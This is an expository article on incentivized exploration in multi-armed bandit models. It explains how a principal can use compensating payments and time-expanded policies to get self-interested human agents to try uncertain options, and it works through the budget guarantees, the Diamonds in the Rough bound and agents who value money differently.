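# Paying self-interested agents to explore: incentive-compatible payments for trying uncertain options

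## Why people who choose for themselves explore too little

Incentivized exploration, which draws on economics and computer science, is the study of how to get people to try uncertain options when they would rather take what already looks good. One party, the principal, wants to learn which of several options is best but must rely on self-interested agents to try them. For example, an online shop wants to know which of its many similar cameras is best, but only customers can buy and review them. A funding agency wants scientists to test a risky line of research, but the scientists may prefer safe projects that bring quick results. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) gives both examples, along with volunteer bird counts, where the organisers want coverage of neglected areas but volunteers like to go where sightings are reliable. In such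 cases the principal can offer money, advice, or both.

### The bandit model

Most of the theory rests on the multi-armed bandit, a model of repeated choice among options whose rewards nobody knows in advance. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which someone picks one option each round and receives a reward drawn from that option's fixed distribution. Nobody sees the rewards the other options would have given, so the only way to learn about an option is to choose it. Exploration is trying an option to learn about it, and exploitation is taking the option that looks best on present evidence.

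Before any trial, people have a prior, which is a probability distribution over how good each option might be. After each result they revise it by Bayes' rule, and the revised distribution is the posterior. For an option that either succeeds or fails, they can do this by counting successes and failures. Someone who starts with the equivalent of one past success and one past failure expects the option to succeed half the time. After one real failure, the count is one success in three results, and the expected success rate drops to a third.

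The regret of a way of choosing is the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best option, and Bayesian regret is the average of this loss over the prior. Some regret is unavoidable, because finding the best option takes a few bad rounds. Good bandit algorithms keep regret to roughly the square root of the number of rounds even in the worst case, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If regret instead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the average loss per round does not shrink to zero, and theorists count that as a failure to learn.

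Some models have no last round. To keep totals finite, they multiply a reward that arrives t rounds from now by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. OPT is then the expected discounted reward that the principal could earn by choosing the options directly. When the options are independent of one another, the principal achieves OPT by always choosing the option with the highest Gittins index. An option's Gittins index is the sure payment per round that the principal would find exactly as attractive as the chance to keep trying that option. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) describe this as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one, and they caution that the rule solves only a limited range of problems exactly.

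### Ten agents and an untried option

Suppose a familiar option gives a reward of 0.5 every time. A new option has a 0.4 chance of giving 1 every time, and otherwise always gives 0. Ten agents choose once each, one after another, and each sees all earlier choices and their rewards.

The first agent takes the familiar option because it pays a guaranteed 0.5, while the new one pays an expected 0.4. Nobody learns anything about the new option, so the other nine agents face the same comparison and make the same choice, and the ten earn 5 in total.

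Suppose the principal pays the first agent 0.1 to try the new option, which just makes up for the expected reward the agent gives up. That agent's expected reward from the new option is 0.4. The other nine see the result. With probability 0.4 they all take the new option and earn 1 each, and with probability 0.6 they go back to the familiar one and earn 0.5 each, so each expects 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The group's expected reward is 0.4 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.7, or 6.6 after subtracting the payment.

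The trial lowers one person's payoff by 0.1 and raises the payoffs of the nine others by 0.2 each, or 1.8 in total. Economists call such an effect on bystanders an externality. The nine gain more than enough to compensate the person who runs the trial, but they arrive only after the decision is made. A myopic agent, who considers only the present round, has no reason to give up any payoff for information that only later people will use.

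Even far-sighted agents explore too little if someone else might explore first. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2020) describes a conflict in which each agent wants to exploit but wants earlier agents to have explored. The principal represents the people who come later. *Incentivizing exploration* (Frazier, Kempe and colleagues, 2014) models this split with selfish, myopic agents who would always exploit if unpaid, and a principal who cares about the whole discounted stream of rewards and pays to change their choices.

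In the example, a group of ten agents that knew from the start which option was better would expect 0.7 each, or 7 in total. Ten agents left to choose for themselves have an expected regret of 2, and a thousand would have an expected regret of 200. If the first agent tries the new option, the expected regret is 0.3 for any number of agents. The discounted version, with γ = 0.9 and no last agent, gives the same totals. Always choosing the familiar option is worth 5, and trying the new option once and then choosing the better one is worth 6.7, which is OPT. The new option's Gittins index is about 0.87, well above the familiar option's 0.5, so a principal who could choose directly would try the new option first.

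### Showing everyone the results

Publishing all past results, as review sites partly do, lets people copy good discoveries but gives nobody a reason to make them. Agents who see the whole record and choose for themselves follow what computer scientists call the greedy algorithm, which always takes the option with the best current estimate.

When each agent picks whichever of two options has the higher expected reward, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability that nobody ever tries the initially less promising option is at least the difference between the two prior expectations. Mark Sellke proved this bound, and Slivkins (2021) presents it in *Exploration and Persuasion*. The proof uses the favourite's lead in expected reward, recomputed after every result. Because agents update by Bayes' rule, the lead on average stays where it began. Somebody tries the other option only when the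 lead has fallen to zero or below, and if nobody ever does, the lead is at most 1. The average can therefore equal the starting lead only if the probability that nobody tries the other option is at least that large.

The theorem gives only a lower bound on the probability that no one ever tries the new option, and the true probability can be much higher. Suppose the familiar option also has an unknown but fixed value, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while the new option's expected value is still 0.4. The first agent takes the familiar option because its expected value is 0.5, and everyone then learns its actual value. If that value is above 0.4, no one ever tries the new option. This happens with probability 0.6, while the theorem guarantees only 0.1. In the ten-agent example the probability is 1, because the familiar option always pays 0.5 and trying it can't make the new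 one look better.

When outcomes are noisy, people can also abandon a good option after bad luck. Suppose the familiar option always pays 0.45 and people start with the one-success, one-failure belief about a new option. They expect the new option to pay 0.5, so the first agent tries it. Even if its true success rate is 80%, this first try has a 20% chance of failing. After a failure, the expected payoff falls to one third, below 0.45, and no later agent tries the new option again.

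People can explore too little even when their estimates of the options are biased. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a model in which agents see the full record of two options. Each agent may value an option at any number inside a confidence band around its average so far, so some can be optimists, others pessimists, and others can lean towards recent results. A parameter η sets the width of the band. The probability that all but a few agents choose the worse option is at least of order e^(−cη) for some constant c. This lower bound shrinks as the band widens, but for any fixed η it stays above zero however many agents there are, and regret grows in proportion to the number of agents.

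Pessimists do about as badly as agents who take the averages at face value, but even a small share of optimists helps a lot. In the ten-agent example, a single agent who wrongly put the new option's chance at 0.6 would try it without being paid, and every later agent would benefit.

Underexploration is a different failure from the herding that economists have studied since the early 1990s. In herding models, people have private hints about which option is better but see only what others chose, so later people don't learn some of those hints. In the bandit model, later agents see every result, but information is missing because earlier agents didn't try the uncertain options enough to produce it.

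Greedy choice sometimes succeeds, and in those cases a principal doesn't need to pay for exploration. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when it succeeds for problems where people know in advance how the options' values relate to one another and the list of possibilities is finite. It succeeds if learning the exact value of any inferior option reveals that the option is inferior. Otherwise, some starting data will leave it stuck for good with positive probability. The ten-agent example doesn't meet this condition because the familiar option pays 0.5 whether the new one is worth 1 or 0. If people knew that the two values added up to 1.5, they could work out from the familiar 0.5 that the new option pays 1, and they would choose it without being paid to.

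If people's tastes differ enough and rewards depend linearly on personal characteristics, someone will usually have their own reasons to try each option. Slivkins and colleagues cite large-scale experiments in which some settings confirmed the need to explore, while greedy choice did well in others. They also acknowledge that the probability of getting stuck, though positive, may be very small, so the expected loss may also be very small for a modest number of agents.

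### Agents who choose more than once

Few real customers choose exactly once. Someone who will use a product repeatedly gets some of the benefit of trying it, which should weaken the externality. In the running example, suppose an agent makes m choices in a row and cares about the total reward, and let p be the chance that the new option is good. Trying it first gives an expected total of pm + (1 − p)(m − 1)/2, while staying with the familiar option gives m/2, so the trial is worthwhile when p is greater than 1/(m + 1). For a single choice this threshold is 1/2, which is why p = 0.4 was not enough. With two choices it is 1/3, so the agent tries the new option without payment.

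Agents who each make more choices will try options that are less likely to be good, but only down to some minimum probability. For example, agents with ten choices each would still not try an option with a one-in-twenty chance of being good, however many agents came along.

In the noisy version, even an agent who gets to choose twice may not explore. The option that had a bad start now has an expected payoff of a third. If the next agent tries it, a third of the time it succeeds, giving 1 now and an expected 0.5 in the second round. Otherwise it gives nothing, and the agent switches to the familiar option for 0.45. Trying the new option therefore has an expected total of 0.8, compared with 0.9 from taking the familiar option twice, so the agent doesn't try it.

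*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) proves that people who choose for themselves typically explore too little, even when each makes several choices. In its model, each agent controls a short run of choices, sees all earlier results, pays a small cost for every option selected and may skip a round. For any fixed length of run and any prior in the family of models studied, the agents collectively give up on the better option with positive probability, and Bayesian regret grows in proportion to time. This holds whether an agent cares about the sum of the rewards, the best of them (as when someone generates several images and keeps one) or the worst. An exception arises when two options have fixed, noiseless values and each agent has two choices and cares only about the better result. The first agent then tries both options, so every later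 agent knows which is better.

The proofs assume that agents see the full record, or at least the number of trials and the average reward for each option. What happens when agents see only part of the record is an open question, even when each agent chooses only once. Other research studies agents who keep choosing forever and observe one another's results. Banihashem and colleagues explain that each of these agents could eventually find the best option alone, but the problem is that everyone prefers to let the others explore.

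### Obedience, truthful reporting and participation

A principal who wants to change this must make the desired behaviour worthwhile for each agent. Economists express this requirement as inequalities called incentive constraints, three of which matter here.

Obedience means that the agent takes the option the principal wants. With payments, this requires that option's expected reward plus payment to be at least as high as that of every alternative. The 0.1 payment in the running example only just meets this condition, since 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so a careful principal would pay slightly more to break the tie.

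If the principal only gives advice, obedience has to come from what the agent infers from the advice. A recommendation is Bayesian incentive-compatible, or BIC, if an agent who knows the shared prior and the principal's policy expects to do best by following it. Slivkins writes the condition, for a recommended option a and any other option b, as

E[μₐ − μ_b | a recommended, earlier agents complied] ≥ 0,

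where μ is an option's true average reward. The agent also knows their place in the queue but does not see what happened to the people before them. Recommending the new option to the opening agent in the running example violates the condition, because that agent knows the principal has no results yet and still expects 0.4 against 0.5.

Truthful reporting matters when the trial has a cost that only the agent knows, such as time, effort or discomfort. The principal may have to ask for this cost, and the agent may exaggerate it. If the principal reimburses whatever figure the agent names, an agent whose cost is 0.1 gains by reporting 0.3. The truthful-reporting constraint requires that the agent's payment minus true cost be at least as high after an honest report as after any other.

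The strongest form of incentive compatibility is dominant-strategy truthfulness, which means that reporting the truth is best for an agent whatever the others report. Many natural schemes don't have this property. Suppose two agents each name a price for running the trial, and the principal hires the one with the lower price and pays that price. An agent with a cost of 0.1 should ask for 0.29 if the rival will ask for 0.30, but 0.15 if the rival will ask for 0.16. The scheme is not dominant-strategy truthful because an agent's best report depends on what the rival will ask.

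As used here, Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) concerns following advice, while dominant-strategy truthfulness concerns reporting. BIC holds on average over everything the agent considers possible, and it relies on the agent having the right prior, understanding the policy, trusting the principal to stick to it and assuming that earlier agents complied. Slivkins acknowledges that real people may be averse to risk, reason only approximately, or dislike being singled out to explore. Under a dominant-strategy truthful scheme, agents don't need to predict what others will report, but they do need to know their own cost. That is a real restriction when the purpose of the trial is to learn what the option is worth.

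Participation, also called individual rationality, requires that no truthful agent does worse by taking part than by taking their best alternative. In the running example, a customer who can always buy the familiar product has an alternative worth 0.5. A contractor with no other work might have an alternative worth zero, so the payment only has to cover the cost. The requirement normally applies to the average outcome, so an agent can still be unlucky and end up worse off. An agent who accepts 0.1 to try the new option has a 0.6 chance of ending up with only 0.1 in total, compared with 0.5 from the familiar option, so someone who dislikes risk would want a larger payment.

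### What the principal can see

The constraints that cause trouble depend on what the principal observes. In Slivkins's model of advice, the principal sees both the option an agent chose and the reward that followed, while other agents see neither. The advice can influence agents because the principal knows more than they do. Models with payments, such as that of Han and colleagues, usually let the agents see the state of every option too, and the principal influences them only through payments.

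Often only the agent knows its cost of exploring. If the principal also knows it, the principal does not need the agent to report it truthfully and can pay exactly that amount. Otherwise, the agent can usually get more than its cost.

The principal may also be unable to see which option the agent chose. In an example from Han and colleagues, a funding agency that sees a good result may be unable to tell whether the scientist pursued an ambitious plan or stumbled on the finding. In the running example, the principal can infer the choice from the reward, because only the familiar option ever pays 0.5. But if the principal has to rely on the agent to report the reward, the agent could take the familiar option, report that the new one paid nothing, and collect the 0.1 payment as well. Later agents would then have a false record of failure for an option that nobody has tried.

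## Compensating payments and what a budget buys

In the ten-agent example, a payment of 0.1 was enough to get the first agent to try the new option. *Incentivizing exploration* develops a general theory of how much a principal has to spend in the simplest case, where everyone sees all past results and the principal sees which option each agent takes. Its main theorem gives the share of OPT that a principal can guarantee with a given budget, whatever the options are.

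### The compensating payment

An option's posterior mean is its expected reward given all results so far. Each round, the principal announces payments, and a new agent takes the option whose posterior mean plus payment is highest.

Let x be the highest posterior mean among the available options, and let y be the posterior mean of the option that the principal wants the agent to take. The smallest payment that gets the agent to take that option is x − y, called the compensating payment. It makes the two options equally attractive to the agent, and the model assumes that agents break ties the way the principal wants.

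The payment needed changes as results come in. Suppose the noisy new option from before competes with a familiar option that always pays 0.45. After one failure, the new option's posterior mean is 1/3, so the principal must pay about 0.12 for another trial. After a second failure, the mean is 1/4 and the payment rises to 0.20. If the first trial had succeeded instead, the mean would be 2/3 and agents would try the option without payment.

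The compensating payment depends only on the two options' mean rewards, not on how much could be learned from a trial. If the familiar option pays 0.5 on average, promoting an option that certainly pays 0.4 costs the same as promoting one that has a 0.4 chance of always paying 1 and otherwise always pays 0. Only the second is worth promoting, so the principal needs a separate rule, such as the Gittins index, to decide which trials to buy.

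An agent who accepts the payment expects y + (x − y) = x, the same as from the favourite. Agents therefore expect to lose nothing by accepting, and the principal pays no information rent. The principal can pay this little only because it knows both means and how agents weigh money against reward. The 2014 model assumes that all agents value money and reward one-to-one, an assumption Han and colleagues relax.

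The principal discounts payments at the same rate as rewards. This is natural if γ is the probability that the process continues after each round, so that γ = 0.9 means ten rounds on average. Let ρ be the total reward before subtracting payments and b the budget, both as fractions of OPT. A pair (ρ, b) is achievable if, for every set of options and starting beliefs, the principal can earn an expected reward of at least ρ × OPT while spending at most b × OPT in expectation.

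In the running example with γ = 0.9, OPT is 6.7 and agents earn 5 without payments, so ρ is 0.75. The single payment of 0.1, about 1.5% of OPT, raises ρ to 1. The theorem also has to cover much harder problems, in which the principal might need to pay in many rounds.

### Letting agents choose some of the time

A principal with enough money could pay agents to follow the optimal policy in every round. With a smaller budget, it has to let them choose without payment in some rounds. *Incentivizing exploration* uses time-expanded policies, which select those rounds at random.

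The principal first picks a planning policy, which is a rule for choosing options that it would like to follow. In each round, with probability p, it offers nothing and the agent takes the option with the highest posterior mean. Otherwise, it offers the compensating payment for the planning policy's next option, which is zero if that option already has the highest posterior mean. The planning policy advances only in rounds where the principal makes this offer, so its steps are spread over a longer time.

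The reason for a fixed coin is that the free rounds can offset the paid ones exactly. Suppose the principal counts each unit of payment as a loss of λ units of reward, so λ is the price of money. In a free round the expected reward is x. In a paid round it is y, and the principal also pays x − y. The average value of a round, after charging for payments, is

p·x + (1 − p)·[y − λ(x − y)] = y + (x − y)·[p − λ(1 − p)].

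When p = λ/(1 + λ), the last bracket is zero and the round is worth exactly y, the expected reward of the planned option. For example, if x = 0.5, y = 0.4 and λ = 2, then p = 2/3. A free round is worth 0.5 and a paid round is worth 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the average is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.4.

The right p depends only on λ, the weight the principal puts on money, and not on the options. When λ is higher, the principal leaves agents alone more often. The calculation also removes x, which would otherwise be hard to handle because the favourite's posterior mean in a late round depends on everything that earlier agents found, while y depends on a planning policy that the principal chose.

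### Keeping the planning policy on its own track

To use this result, the principal has to know how y develops over time. This would be easiest if the planned options had the same expected rewards as when the principal chooses directly and follows the planning policy from the start. That may not hold, because the free rounds produce observations that the planning policy would not have had at the same stage.

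The solution is to base the number of results used on paid trials alone. When the principal consults the planning policy, it counts each option's paid trials and uses only that many of the option's earliest results, whether those came from paid or free trials. In an example from Han and colleagues, agents try an option for pay in rounds 1 and 6 and for free in round 3. Because two of the trials were paid, the principal uses the first two results, which came from rounds 1 and 3.

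With this rule, the planning policy has the same information after n paid rounds as it would after running alone for n steps. The planned option stays the same until the next paid round, however many free rounds come in between.

Agents see the full record, so the principal has to calculate the compensating payment from it. Suppose a paid trial of the noisy option succeeds, and then two agents try it without payment and both trials fail. The planning policy still uses a posterior mean of 2/3, but agents use 2/5. If the policy calls for the noisy option in the next paid round, the principal has to pay 0.05 for it, even though the full record now favours the familiar option, at 0.45.

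The calculation still holds with the extra results because, on average, they leave the option's posterior mean unchanged, just as the favourite's lead stayed level in Sellke's proof. This must hold for every option in the model, so the model excludes options that predictably improve with practice or wear out with use.

A principal who used every result would often choose better in practice. The proof needs the restriction because it compares the paid rounds with the planning policy step by step, which is valid only if both have the same information.

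### Planning with a smaller discount factor

The principal must wait for a paid round before taking the next step of its planning policy, so the steps are delayed. It should therefore not plan with its own discount factor γ.

Suppose a step has just become the next one due. Until a paid round comes, every round is worth that step's expected reward on average. The chance that it is still due one round later is p, two rounds later p², and so on. Its total weight is therefore

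1 + γp + (γp)² + … = 1/(1 − γp).

The principal moves on after a wait that ends each round with probability 1 − p. The average discount over that wait is

η = (1 − p)γ + p(1 − p)γ² + p²(1 − p)γ³ + … = (1 − p)γ/(1 − pγ),

which is smaller than γ whenever p is above zero. Let v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on be the expected rewards of the planning policy's successive steps. The total value of the time-expanded policy, after charging λ for each unit of payment, is

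(v₀ + η·v₁ + η²·v₂ + …)/(1 − γp).

The sum in brackets is the planning policy's discounted reward for a principal with discount factor η. To maximize this sum, the principal should plan with the policy that is optimal for η, which it can find by computing Gittins indices with η instead of γ.

With γ = 0.9 and p = 2/3, η is 0.75. The new option in the running example has a Gittins index of 0.87 at γ = 0.9 and 0.73 at η = 0.75. Both are above the familiar option's 0.5, so the principal still pays for a trial. An option with only a 15% chance of always paying 1 has an index of 0.64 at γ = 0.9 but 0.41 at η = 0.75. A principal choosing directly would try it, but the time-expanded policy would not pay for a trial.

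### How much impatience can cost

The proof now needs to relate OPT(η), the best reward for someone with discount factor η, to OPT(γ), the best reward for the more patient principal. *Incentivizing exploration* proves that for any set of options

OPT(η) ≥ [(1 − γ)/(1 − η)]² × OPT(γ),

and that no better bound holds for every set.

The bound contains a square because a patient searcher both makes more tries that count and values each find more. In the extreme case, there is an endless supply of untried options. Each has a 1/M chance of paying M·r in every round, for some small r, and otherwise pays nothing. The best policy is to keep trying new options until one pays. Each try has a 1/M chance of finding a stream worth M·r/(1 − γ), so on average it is worth r/(1 − γ). When M is very large, success is so rare that the search goes on almost indefinitely, and its total value is close to r/(1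 − γ)². With η in place of γ, the total is r/(1 − η)², and the ratio between the two totals is exactly the bound.

For γ = 0.9 and η = 0.75, the ratio is (0.1/0.25)² = 0.16, so an impatient optimum can be as low as 16% of the patient one. The time-expanded policy also gains a factor of 1/(1 − γp), which is 2.5 here, so the combined guarantee is 0.16 × 2.5 = 0.4.

In general, 1 − η = (1 − γ)/(1 − γp), so the bound becomes OPT(η) ≥ (1 − γp)² × OPT(γ). Dividing by 1 − γp gives

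reward − λ × payments ≥ (1 − γp) × OPT, with p = λ/(1 + λ).

A principal who knows the weight λ on payments can therefore choose the coin's probability p before seeing any of the options. If a unit of payment counts as much as a unit of reward, then λ = 1 and p = 1/2, and for γ = 0.9 the guarantee is 55% of OPT after subtracting payments.

### From a price to a budget

A principal with a fixed budget rather than a given λ can adjust p, for any particular set of options, until expected payments use up the budget. A lower p means more paid rounds, and at p = 0 the principal pays for the optimal policy's choice every time. If the budget covers even that, the principal earns OPT.

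Expected spending may jump as p changes, because the planning policy also changes. The principal then randomises between a policy that spends slightly less than the budget and one that spends slightly more, so that average spending matches the budget.

Whatever p the principal ends up with, it corresponds to the price λ = p/(1 − p). The guarantee for that price, with payments equal to b × OPT, becomes

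reward ≥ (1 − γλ/(1 + λ) + λb) × OPT.

The principal can't choose λ here, because the options determine which p uses up the budget. It can therefore count only on the lowest value that the bracket takes for any λ. Writing s for 1 + λ, the bracket equals

1 − γ − b + γ/s + b·s.

The last two terms are smallest when s = √(γ/b), where they add up to 2√(γb). The guaranteed share of OPT is then

ρ = 1 − γ + 2√(γb) − b = 1 − (√γ − √b)²,

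and this rearranges to

√b + √(1 − ρ) = √γ.

The formula applies for budgets up to b = γ, where ρ reaches 1. By the theorem, pairs are achievable if the left side is greater than √γ and not achievable if it is less. The theorem does not cover pairs exactly on the curve, but a principal can get as close as it likes to the figures in this table, which is for γ = 0.9.

| Budget b (share of OPT) | Guaranteed reward ρ (share of OPT) | Price λ where the guarantee is lowest | Chance p of a free round at that price | Planning discount factor η |
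|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | no finite price | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The first row is the guarantee for agents left alone. The first agent takes the option with the highest posterior mean, and later agents do at least as well on average, so the agents' total discounted reward is at least the first agent's expected reward divided by 1 − γ. That expected reward is OPT(0), because a principal with discount factor zero would care only about the first round. By the bound on impatience, OPT(0) is at least (1 − γ)² × OPT(γ). The total is therefore at least (1 − γ) × OPT(γ), or 10% of OPT(γ).

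The guaranteed reward rises fastest when the budget is small. A budget of 1% of OPT raises the guarantee from 10% to 28%, and a budget of 10% raises it to 60%. Increasing the budget from 10% to 40% adds another 30 points, and increasing it from 40% to 90% adds only 10. The price λ in the table measures how much the guarantee rises per unit of added budget. At b = 0.1, a small increase in the budget raises the guaranteed reward by twice as much, and at b = 0.4 by half as much.

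As γ approaches 1 and future rewards matter more, the guaranteed share of OPT without payments falls to zero, because agents may ignore an option that would have kept giving good rewards for a very long time. With a payment budget of 10% of OPT, the guaranteed share is at least about 53% for every γ.

### Diamonds in the rough

The derivation so far gives what time-expanded policies can guarantee. *Incentivizing exploration* shows that no payment scheme can guarantee more, using a family of problems called Diamonds in the Rough in which no scheme can beat the formula. Han and colleagues describe these problems in detail.

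One option is safe and pays 1 − γ in every round, for a discounted total of 1. There are also infinitely many long shots. Each has a 1/M chance of being a diamond, which pays (1 − γ)·B·M in every round, and otherwise it never pays. M is very large, and B is a number between 1 − γ and 1 that sets how attractive the long shots are.

A long shot's expected reward for one round is (1 − γ)·B, which is less than the safe option's 1 − γ, so unpaid agents never try one. But a principal who could choose directly would keep trying long shots until a diamond turned up, for an expected total reward of B/(1 − γ), which is more than 1.

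Let γ = 0.9 and B = 0.25. The safe option yields 0.1 a round and a long shot yields 0.025 on average, so the compensating payment is 0.075. Unpaid agents earn a discounted total of 1, which is 40% of OPT (2.5). Paying for a long shot in every round would raise the total to 2.5 and cost a discounted 0.75, or 30% of OPT. Each unit of money therefore buys 1.5/0.75 = 2 units of extra reward.

With a budget of 10% of OPT, the principal can spend 0.25. This buys 0.5 of extra reward, for a total of 1.5, or 60% of OPT, as in the table. The money covers one round in three, which matches the table's p of 2/3.

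No other scheme could achieve more with the same budget. A failed long shot reveals nothing about the others, and the safe option reveals nothing. Until someone finds a diamond, the principal faces the same choice at the same price every round and can decide only how many rounds to pay for. Offering less than 0.075 would change no agent's choice, and offering more would waste money.

The hardest problem is different for each budget. When B = 0.25, a principal with 30% of OPT to spend could pay for the whole search and earn all of OPT, although the formula guarantees only 84% for that budget. For a budget of b = 0.4, the worst case has B = 1/7. The safe option then earns 70% of OPT, a full search costs 60% of OPT, and each unit of money spent adds only half a unit of reward.

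At the no-budget end of the table, the worst case has B just below 1. The long shots then look almost as good as the safe option even for a single round, so a tiny payment each round would get agents to search, and OPT is nearly ten times what they earn without payments. At the other end, with a budget of 90%, the worst case has B just above 0.1. The safe option then already earns nearly all of OPT, and the principal would have to spend about 90% of OPT to gain the tiny remainder. A principal willing to accept slightly less than OPT would have no reason to spend that much.

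### Outside the worst case

The formula describes the hardest problem for each budget, so it shouldn't be used as a forecast. In the running example, the principal needed a budget of 1.5% of OPT to earn all of OPT, but the formula guarantees only 32% for that budget. Agents left alone in the example earned 75% of OPT, against a worst case of 10%. The time-expanded policy would also earn all of OPT in the example, because 0.1 covers the only payment the optimal policy ever needs and the principal would set p to zero.

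Diamonds in the Rough are hard because the prizes are both huge and extremely rare. With B = 0.25 again and M = 1,000, a diamond pays 25 a round, 250 times as much as the safe option. If the process has a 10% chance of ending after each round, a principal who always pays for long shots will find a diamond in only about one run in a hundred and earn nothing in the rest. OPT and the reward that the theorem guarantees are both averages over these runs, so neither describes what a principal should expect to see in a single run. An online shop choosing among similar cameras is unlikely to face prizes this large and rare.

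Many real problems have a large number of good options rather than a few extraordinary ones. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, studied problems in which the number of options is at least the square root of the number of rounds, and the chance that an option is within a small distance of the best possible value is proportional to that distance. In 400 simulated runs comparing several algorithms, a greedy rule did very well and beat a version of a standard exploring algorithm that is optimal in theory up to logarithmic factors. The greedy rule was likely to settle on one of the many good options, while the exploring algorithms spent too many rounds on inferior ones.

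This result is only partly reassuring for a principal, because the greedy rule begins by trying every option once. Self-interested agents might not do that, especially if some options look worse at the start. The principal might then still have to pay for a first round of trials, but could stop paying after that.

Differences in taste can also reduce the payments needed. Chen, Frazier and Kempe (2018) proved in *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users* that total payments need not grow with the number of agents if every option is the favourite of at least a fixed fraction of them.

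The formula also doesn't show that, when the options stay the same, the payment becomes a smaller share of OPT as γ rises. In the running example with γ = 0.99, which means a hundred rounds on average, OPT rises to 69.7 while the payment is still 0.1, or 0.14% of OPT. The worst-case guarantee doesn't improve in this way because it allows a different set of options for each γ. A more patient principal can face rarer and more valuable diamonds, and searching for them never becomes a small part of the total.

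Results are therefore more hopeful when the problem is fixed and the number of rounds grows. *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* (2018) describes a scheme that comes close to the best possible result with any positive budget, provided that enough agents arrive, and a smaller budget requires more agents. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) covers an infinite range of options in which similar options have similar rewards. In its scheme, both regret and total payments grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average payment per agent shrinks towards zero.

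Neither kind of result replaces the other. A result about long horizons is of little use to a principal if only ten customers will arrive, while the 2014 formula holds for any γ. But the formula states the budget as a share of OPT, so the principal has to calculate OPT, which requires an accurate prior over every option. To match its spending to the budget, the principal also has to work out in advance how much each p would cost for its actual options.

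Some of the model's other assumptions matter more in practice than the worst case. Han and colleagues point out that agents in the model deal with the principal only once. An agent who expected to return might choose an option to help or hinder the principal's learning, and so influence later payments. They also warn that a customer who gets a discount may see or rate the product differently. If discounts led to kinder reviews, the payments would bias the results the principal was paying for.

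*Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) acknowledges that money can replace a long and costly initial stage of persuading agents by recommendation, but only where regulation and ethics allow payments. Even then, a principal who doesn't know how much an agent values money can't be sure that a payment of x − y will be enough.

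## Setting payments when agents' preferences are unknown

In the running example, the compensating payment of 0.1 won't get customers to try the new option if they care twice as much about quality as about money, because they need 0.2. Han and colleagues point out that a professional photographer may be much less willing than an amateur to accept a worse camera in exchange for a discount.

### Agents who value money differently

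Han and colleagues give each agent a conversion ratio r, the amount of reward the agent considers worth one unit of money. If the principal offers c for the planned option, the agent takes it when y + r·c is at least x, so the smallest sufficient payment is (x − y)/r. The principal knows how r varies across the population but not the arriving agent's r. It may have a signal, such as the customer's past purchases, to update its beliefs about r.

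Any offer now splits the agents into those with high ratios, who accept, and the rest, who take the favourite. Time-expanded policies leave a random share of rounds unpaid, and this variation among agents can replace that randomization. Suppose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and the principal has no signal. If it offers exactly x − y, agents with a ratio of at least 1 accept, so half the agents follow the plan and half choose the favourite.

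To have a share q of the agents choose the favourite after signal s, the principal offers (x − y)/F_s⁻¹(q). Here F_s⁻¹(q) is the ratio that a share q of the agents with that signal fall below. Let p_s be the probability of signal s, q_s the share choosing the favourite after it, and p the sum of p_s·q_s over all signals. If each unit of payment counts as a loss of λ, the average value of a round is

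y + (x − y)·[p − λ·Σ p_s(1 − q_s)/F_s⁻¹(q_s)].

When the bracket is not negative, a round is worth at least y, the planned option's expected reward, and the principal can guarantee a fraction 1 − γp of OPT after subtracting payments. The principal therefore wants the smallest p that keeps the bracket nonnegative. Finding this p means solving a convex program, an optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently because any local optimum is also the overall optimum. The principal can solve it once, before seeing any of the options.

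The table applies this method to the evenly spread ratios, with λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and x − y = 0.1.

| What the principal knows about an agent's ratio | Offer | Share of agents choosing the favourite | Guaranteed share of OPT, after payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only how ratios vary overall | 0.10 to everyone | 50% | 55% |
| Whether it is above or below 1 | 0.087 if above, 0.123 if below | 48% | 57% |
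| Its exact value | 0.1/r, only if r is at least 0.85 | 43% | 62% |

In the first row, an agent with a ratio of 2 receives 0.10 although 0.05 would have been enough. The agent gets the extra 0.05, an information rent, because the principal does not know the ratio. In the last row, the principal pays no rent and makes offers only to the agents who are cheapest to persuade. Han and colleagues prove that this threshold rule is the best way to use exact knowledge of the ratios. Agents lose under this rule because those who are paid are no better off than if they had chosen the favourite.

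Han and colleagues prove that a more informative signal never lowers the guarantee. They compare a signal with a garbled version of it, which someone could compute from the original without learning anything more about the agent. A principal with the original signal could always garble it and act on the result, so they can do at least as well as with the garbled version. Han and colleagues also show that no payment scheme can guarantee more than 1 − γp, again using Diamonds in the Rough.

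Both the program and the matching limit require (1 − q)/F_s⁻¹(q) to be convex in q. Many smooth distributions meet this condition, but a population of two sharply separated groups does not, unless the signal distinguishes them.

People also tend to value extra money less the more they already have. The worst-case guarantee depends only on how much they value extra money when payments are already very large, because the hardest problems can involve rewards so large that small payments are irrelevant. A customer who would do a lot for the first ten dollars but little for the next thousand therefore counts as hard to persuade.

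### Free exploration from varied tastes

Payments are harder to set when agents value money differently, but they can be unnecessary when agents like different things. Chen and colleagues describe each option by several attributes, such as a laptop's weight and battery life. Agents weight these attributes differently and see estimates based on earlier agents' experience. The principal knows how tastes vary across the population but not any particular agent's taste.

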